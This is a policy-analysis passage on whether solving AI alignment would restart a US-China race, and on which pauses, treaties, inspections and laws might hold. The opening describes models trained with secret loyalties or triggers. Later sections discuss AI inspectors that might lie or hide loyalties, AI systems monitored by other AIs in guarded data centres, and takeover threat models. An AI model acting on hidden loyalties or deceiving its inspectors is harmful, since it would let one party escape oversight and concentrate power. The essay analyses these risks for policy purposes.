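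Plotters might not need open control of an AI system. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises work by Kwon and colleagues on models that someone has trained to secretly advance a particular person's interests. The loyalty could appear only after a certain trigger, or the model could use its own judgement about when to help. An executive could sell such a model to an army that believed the model was obeying the government. Kwon and colleagues call the threat serious but addressable, and want researchers to build examples and test defences against them.

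*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) finds that slow consolidation is probably more plausible than an outright coup. Officials would still sign orders, but the computer systems they relied on would determine which orders were possible. Dividing armed power among several organisations is a traditional defence against coups. The same approach could work for AI, for example if the army and the police used systems from different suppliers. It would fail if one group could disable every means of recovery, perhaps because both suppliers used the same data centre.

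Once in power, such a group might be very hard to remove. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never fades.

A company with no rivals could also seize power, but a race makes a seizure of power more likely in two ways. It leaves less time to set up checks on whoever controls the systems, and it gives governments a reason for secrecy, which hides abuses as well as research. Fear of a coup can't be relied on to slow the race, because it might restrain a president who expected to be the victim, but not a group that planned to take part.

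### Does it matter who wins?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is much less worried about the winner. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), he argues that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in a way that changed the balance of power. Edison and Ford grew rich, and today every developed country has electricity and cars. If AI is like these technologies, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can steal or copy what it lacks.

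The exception is a sudden takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. Alexander thinks alignment would probably fail in that case, because nobody would have time to correct each version before the next one arrived. But even if alignment held, he sees little reason to fear the winner. He argues that China's leader put Uighurs in camps because he was afraid of revolt, and no one could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. With whole star systems to share out, a ruler could let everyone live well while giving up almost nothing. Alexander would not give up any substantial chance of human survival to get a better winner.

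Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on the condition that the ruler is "not actively a sadist". Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests this condition may not hold, because someone who seizes the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Such a ruler might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to. Forethought calls the note rough, and leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. It also concedes part of Alexander's point, because a ruler who already has everything gains less by mistreating people.

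Others disagree with Forethought's ranking. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that several people on the site had earlier concluded that a human takeover was probably better. Nobody has evidence about how an unchallengeable ruler with unlimited wealth would behave, because every ruler in history could still lose power. Fear of losing it explains some but not all of their cruelty.

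Alexander's argument concerns life after the race, so it does not rule out a war during it. It also weakens premise 3 at least as much as premise 5, because a leader who believed that the winner's identity hardly mattered would have little reason to race, and a pause could survive the breakthrough. The danger is that leaders may race because they do not believe Alexander, even if he is right.

### Later systems and old solutions

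Alignment that works on one generation of AI may fail on the next. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned system might not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. They compare the complacency that could follow an apparent success to attitudes toward nuclear weapons, where people behave as if deterrence will always work because it has worked so far.

A race increases the danger because it continues after the first aligned system is built. That system's owner will want a stronger one before a rival has it, and can order the aligned AI to build it quickly. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if developers take the time to adapt and test their alignment method, and a 10% chance if they reuse the old one unchanged. Over five generations, the total chance is about 5% with the extra work and 41% without it. Developers might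 skip the work even if they knew how to do it, because it takes time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a race changes who holds power, even if no disaster happens. When shortcuts bring faster growth, the least careful countries and companies pull ahead. By the third or fourth generation, the people who have always tested the least may be deciding how much testing is enough.

An alignment method that worked on every later system would remove this danger, so the danger arises only if the breakthrough is less general than its owners think. War or a seizure of power could follow even if the method were perfect.

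### Could aligned AI solve the rest?

One reader of Herd's essay argued that if alignment gives people a superhuman adviser, they could ask it how to avoid a war or a coup. Every leader in the race would have such an adviser, and it would presumably warn them if it could see disaster coming. If cooperation would leave most of them better off, their advisers would tell them so unless ordered to be quiet. Herd hoped this was right but was not sure that a better cooperative outcome existed.

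Good advice does not by itself change the incentives. In the two-actor game with a 1% chance of disaster, an honest adviser who cared only about one state's payoff would recommend racing. Since the rival's adviser would do the same, both states would end up worse off than under a mutual pause. They need an agreement that neither can break, and both advisers would recommend one if it were available.

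AI might help to provide it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that could examine both sides' secrets, produce a deal and then forget everything else. AI could also let countries make commitments they could not later undo. These tools might arrive too late, though, because a state could use an early lead to attack or to build something stronger before anyone had negotiated. Binding commitments can also be dangerous, for example if a government commits to retaliating whatever the consequences.

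A simpler suggestion is to tell an obedient AI to do the right thing. Herd replied that someone would still have to specify whom it should be right for. An early AGI would also have to guess at rivals' plans and hidden weapons, so it might not know whether a risky takeover would prevent a catastrophe or cause one.

In *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens argues for pausing AI and responds to the objection that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve all other problems. He replies that almost nobody is working on an AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it, and that an AI that only does what people want leaves the other problems unsolved. An ethical superintelligence might well prevent wars and coups, but premise 5 is about obedient AI, which is also what states would race to own.

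### A pause after alignment is solved

Dickens concludes that the best response to these problems is to stop building more powerful AI until people know how to solve them. His list includes misuse, the gradual loss of human influence, the welfare of animals and AI systems, and the chance that humanity makes a serious moral mistake. Getting any one of them wrong could be catastrophic. If there were five such problems, each with an independent 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving them all would be 33%.

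He thinks the case for a pause is in one way stronger here than for alignment, because companies are at least working on alignment, while they mostly ignore the other problems. But he also thinks it is weaker in another way, because extra time helps only if people use it. Most people care little about the suffering of wild animals, for instance, and an aligned superintelligence might take it more seriously than they would after decades of delay.

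Dickens also considers building AI of roughly human ability, using it to help with the other problems, and pausing before superintelligence. This would keep some of the benefits of progress, but the human-level systems would have to be aligned and resistant to misuse, and the pause would have to begin before AI started improving itself rapidly. He also expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so rapid self-improvement could begin before AI was able to help with the other problems.

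Critics of a pause worry that enforcing it would require an authoritarian government. In their proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict most dangerous technologies, and that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule because an aligned superintelligence could concentrate power in its owner's hands. Their reply is strongest if the inspectors answer to several governments. If one country enforced the ban with its own superintelligence, as in Herd's hopeful ending, the result would be close to the concentration of power that the ban was supposed to prevent.

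A long pause also delays whatever good aligned AI could do, such as curing diseases, and people could die in the meantime whom it would have saved. Supporters of a pause would have to persuade leaders who could gain a great deal by ending it. Moral mistakes about animals or AI systems don't threaten governments, and a leader who expects to control the first superintelligence may want power to be concentrated. The danger of war gives leaders a stronger reason to keep the pause, because one who starts a race could be among the war's first victims.

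## What could keep rivals restrained after a breakthrough

Bans on editing embryos have outlasted several improvements in the tools because they rest on more than fear of an accident. According to premise 4 of the argument, a pause on superintelligence would rest on that fear alone. But rivals might threaten to wreck any project that broke the pause, voters might insist on keeping it, or aligned AI might help states check on each other and reach agreements.

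### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading powers already deter each other from using AI to dominate the world. A state that saw a rival trying this could spy on the project, ruin its training runs with cyberattacks or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Since every state can expect this response, none has much to gain by trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.

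This threat does not depend on fear of an accident, because a superintelligence that obeys a rival government is at least as frightening as one that obeys nobody. But a breakthrough makes racing more attractive, so the threat must be stronger to work. Suppose that in the two-actor game a state gets 1 point if its rival wrecks its project, compared with 3 from a mutual pause. When racing carries a 10% chance of disaster, sabotage would have to succeed at least 41% of the time to deter a state from racing alone. If a breakthrough cuts the chance of disaster to 1%, the figure rises to 59%.

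The rival must also be willing to strike. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of restoring the pause, worth 3 points to the rival, and otherwise leaves the rival defeated with 0. If the strike might start a war in which everyone loses 10 points, striking is better than accepting defeat only if the chance of war is below about 15%. A government might well think the chance of war between two nuclear powers was higher than that.

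The most serious difficulty is noticing the attempt in time. A missile silo is recognisable from outside, but a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look the same as one that answers customers' questions. Bombing a data centre also does not destroy the researchers' knowledge or copies of the model stored elsewhere. And if two states advance side by side in small steps, no single step may seem worth a war, so they could race to superintelligence without either striking the other.

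### Laws and voters

A national law could stop companies from racing even after their executives stopped fearing AI, and voters could punish a government that repealed it. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

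Some of the discontent would remain after an alignment breakthrough. People across the country oppose new data centres because they use so much electricity and affect utility bills, and better alignment would not change that. But much of the political pressure in 2026 came from AI agents hacking into other companies' systems, which better alignment would stop. Once these frightening incidents ended, the public might lose interest in a broader agreement, as it did after the 1963 test ban reduced nuclear fallout.

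American law did not limit the speed of AI development in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds a growing consensus among state lawmakers and foreign governments, centred on requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, which are their own plans for handling severe risks. A company that believed it had solved alignment could put that in its framework and speed up. In June, President Trump signed an order that only invites developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. On 23 July, six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Efforts in the Senate had stalled by late September, and Senator Ted Cruz hoped to resume them after the November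 elections, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Even a strict law would not bind other countries. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium in September, saying "we'll lose the race to China". The two-actor game partly supports his argument. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% and voters in one state would punish a government that raced, lowering its payoff by 3 points. That government will pause whatever its rival does. If the rival races, voters in the pausing state might soon regret the law, because they can expect a payoff of −0.1 when they could have had 1.88 if their state had raced too.

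Lawmakers could address this with a law that lapses if the rival starts to race. The rival would then get 1.88 by racing and 3 by pausing, so it would have a reason to pause as well. But this works only if someone finds out that the rival is racing before it gets far ahead.

### Aligned AI as inspector and negotiator

The safer racing becomes, the better inspectors have to be at catching violations of a mutual pause. Suppose the only penalty for breaking the pause is that the other state races too once it finds out. If racing carries a 10% chance of disaster, the pause is stable when inspectors catch at least 39% of violations in time. If the chance is 1%, they have to catch at least 72%. A safety breakthrough would therefore require much better inspection, though it might also help improve inspection.

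States resist inspections mainly because of what inspectors might learn. Khrushchev refused to allow more than a few visits a year to Soviet test sites, partly because more visits would have revealed how weak the country was. An AI inspector could read every file in a data centre, report only whether the operator had kept to the agreement, and then be erased, like the forgetful negotiators that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine.

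The best objection to using AI inspectors is that an aligned system obeys its operator. An inspector built in America would presumably follow American orders, even to steal secrets, and a clever developer might hide that loyalty in a system both sides had examined. Limiting the inspector to answering yes or no would solve part of the problem, since a one-word answer can reveal little, but the inspector could still lie. The two states would probably have to build the inspector together, or each send its own and compare the results.

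States could also begin with inspections that do not require anyone to trust an AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, described such a system in its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, which recommends what it calls Plan A. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the system in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where auditors from both countries could see what the chips were doing.

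The forecasters estimate that the two states could find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. That leaves little time, because Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

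Besides a way to catch violations, an agreement needs terms that both states prefer to racing. AI negotiators might help find such terms by searching through far more possible deals than diplomats can. For instance, a state that feared falling behind economically might accept a slower pace in return for a guaranteed share of the wealth that AI produced. But AI negotiators could not help if no such terms existed, for example because one state expected to win everything by racing safely.

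### What would end each form of restraint

Whether a breakthrough would restart a race also depends on what the states or companies had agreed to wait for. If they had agreed to pause only until someone solved alignment, a solution would end the pause by design. If they had also set other conditions, premise 4 would be false, at least on paper.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is the shortest of the current proposals. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The table compares it with Plan A, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, the legislation that Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026,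 and the White House Accord.

| Proposal | What ends restraint | Who judges | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Near certainty that AI is fully aligned, around 2040 in the scenario | The American and Chinese governments, and later the AI systems | AI controls weapons such as nuclear missiles, and people still make policy |
| MIRI draft agreement | AI development no longer risks extinction, misuse or geopolitical instability | In practice, the member states | Left for later |
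| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus and public support | No named body | Left open |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No pause proposed, only the means to slow down | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's outline | For each model, passing the tests and completing any waiting period | Outside evaluators and the government | The same rules for the next model |
| White House Accord | Nothing to end, since it sets no limit on speed | The companies, their auditors and their boards | The same controls continue |

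An alignment breakthrough on its own would not meet the conditions in the MIRI agreement, because people could still misuse an obedient system or go to war over it. It would not satisfy the *Statement on Superintelligence* either, unless the public also approved. Under either proposal, restraint ought to continue even after people stop fearing a loss of control. The weakness is in how the conditions would be judged, because nobody has defined how many scientists make a consensus. A government that wanted to race could appoint a panel of optimists and announce that scientists had reached a consensus. After a breakthrough, other governments' objections might be the only thing preventing this.

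Amodei instead proposes rules that have no end date and apply afresh to every model. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A breakthrough would make the tests easier to pass, but all except the loss-of-control test would still be worth running on a model that always did as its operator wished. However, an American law of this kind would not slow Chinese companies.

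The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If governments had those tools before a breakthrough, they could decide afterwards whether to slow down. Without them, governments might want to slow down but be unable to check whether anyone else was doing so.

The White House Accord does even less to slow anyone. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on each model, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' alignment and their potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm, and fix any problems they find. A company could do all of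 this without slowing down, and in Gan's model audits alone do not slow the race. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

### Plan A once alignment looks solved

The AI Futures Project has thought in more detail than most about what should follow a breakthrough. In its scenario, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the early 2030s, companies keep training better models under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop improving the models at roughly the level of the most brilliant people and use millions of these systems to work on alignment and other problems.

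Nobody has to assume the systems are aligned at that stage. They stay inside guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. If one of them then discovers how to align a superintelligence, the discovery happens under inspection, so neither state can easily use it in secret to get ahead. This is the plan's main answer to the argument about breakthroughs. The two states agree on how to share the gains before anyone knows how to make racing safe.

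The plan's final step also requires more than a method for making AI obey. Once everyone is very sure that the systems are fully aligned, governments give them control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but if one of them attempts a coup or orders an unprovoked nuclear attack, the AI refuses. A system that always obeyed its operator would launch the missiles. Alignment in this narrow sense of obedience is what rivals would need in order to race, but it would not be enough for the handover. States might achieve it years before they could safely hand over control, and the agreement would have to last until then.

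The handover does not start a race to superintelligence either. In the scenario, the AI systems begin improving themselves soon after 2040, but Alexander writes that this is for the sake of the story. If they judged that making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, people should let them wait. Rivals would have no power to overrule them, so the race would be over. It is unclear whether any government would accept this, since it would have to hand the weapons that protect it from the other side to machines it had only been assured were fair.

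Before the handover, the states also have to prevent an economic race among aligned systems. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one within ten years. A country with that advantage could crush its rival with ordinary weapons. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties inspect.

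Kokotajlo's team does not count on the agreement lasting indefinitely, and presents the plan as a recommendation that is "plausible enough to aim for", not a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. The treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the two countries fell out over Ukraine, and the last of them expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also make cheating easier, until someone could train a dangerous model on equipment that a university might own. Alexander therefore thinks the two states in the deal should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

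The treaty in the scenario holds until 2040, so one reader in the discussion below the group's announcement went too far in concluding that the team expects it to fall apart. The AI Futures Project also included a longer pause, called Plan S, as an alternative, and a team member wrote in the same discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A".

In another exchange in the same discussion, one reader wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories, to prevent the spread of any algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A second reader asked what would happen if both governments learned of such an algorithm. Each could run it in secret, and inspectors who count chips would not notice. The deal would then hold only if each government feared misalignment so much that it refused to run the algorithm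 even though the other might be running it. A safety breakthrough would remove that fear, and the agreement would then depend entirely on inspections.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that China would accept such a deal, partly because China is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, the United States, which is ahead, has a motive to refuse. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," President Trump told reporters on 26 September, at the end of a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He added that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and compared warnings about AI to other fears that he considers hoaxes. Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to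 build better products than their Chinese competitors.

Even so, the two governments agreed at that summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

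Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

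American policy in the autumn was thus to cooperate on accidents and misunderstandings while competing on capability. The two governments had not agreed to any limit on speed, and the American chip controls slowed only China. Their cooperation rested largely on a shared fear of incidents, and a convincing alignment method would give them less to talk about. The military agreement might weaken as well. Commanders who distrust a machine have good reason to keep a person in charge, but if the machine became reliable, each side would worry that its human decision-makers were slower than the enemy's software.

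The new channels could still be useful after a breakthrough. Officials who have spent years comparing test results would at least know whom to call, and they might be able to judge together whether a new method worked. That would reduce the risk that one government believes in a false breakthrough and the other follows it. But the chip controls work against a joint inspection system. Plan A depends on both countries knowing where nearly all the chips are, and the controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide them.

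### When holding back costs too much

Restraint that outlasts a breakthrough is not always good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks restraint can do more harm than good even while some risk of misalignment remains. Waiting delays the benefits of AI and leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that aligned AI might help prevent.

For example, suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of a misalignment disaster, and that research halves this risk every five years. Suppose also that each year of waiting brings a 0.3% chance of another, equally bad catastrophe that aligned AI would have prevented. Waiting is then worthwhile for 11 years, when the misalignment risk would still be about 2.2%. A twelfth year would add more risk than it removed.

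How long a pause should last depends heavily on how bad the two kinds of disaster are relative to each other. If losing control would mean extinction, and someone considered extinction ten times as bad as the other catastrophes, it would be worth waiting 28 years. People who agree about every probability can therefore disagree by decades about when a pause should end.

With the original numbers, a breakthrough that cut the risk of misalignment to 2% overnight would make it right to end the pause at once. But states could then race so carelessly that they brought the risk back up. The calculation supports allowing faster development, perhaps much faster, but not removing all limits on its speed.

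Others suspect the motives of those who want rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. If evaluations and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company that earns $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, and one that earns $50 million spends 40%. Large companies also get more say in the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in August to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the framework stayed private. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards for the industry.

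Lawmakers could exempt small developers by applying the rules only to the most expensive models. But an exemption does not help a small company that wants to become a large one, and any serious limit on the frontier would probably reduce competition to some extent. Established companies that profit from a rule will lobby to keep it, even when nobody is afraid any more. Their self-interest is an unattractive basis for restraint, but a safety breakthrough would not remove it. It would not restrain a foreign rival, however, and if the companies decided that they could earn more by racing, they would lobby just as hard for repeal.

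Finally, a pause might never end. Officials get blamed for disasters they allow, but nobody can identify the patients a delayed medicine would have saved, so regulators have a reason to keep asking for one more test. If every member state must agree to end the pause, one cautious or self-interested government can prolong it. The condition that AI must no longer threaten geopolitical stability is especially open-ended, because few technologies with military uses could meet it. Alexander, who supports Plan A, worries that holding back technology for too long can trap a civilisation in pessimism and conflict over a fixed amount of wealth.

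Better technology would also make an endless pause more oppressive. While dangerous training requires a data centre the size of a town, inspectors only need to watch sites that large. Once it requires only a few machines, they would have to watch universities, small businesses and perhaps private homes. To avoid that, governments would have to stop all improvement in chips and algorithms.

A fixed end date would prevent this, but if both states knew that the pause would lapse on 1 January 2040, each would spend 2039 getting ready to race and would be tempted to start a little before the other. Raising a shared ceiling in small steps, as in Plan A, avoids a single date on which everything changes. But both governments must agree to each step, and the one that is behind may refuse the next step until it has caught up.
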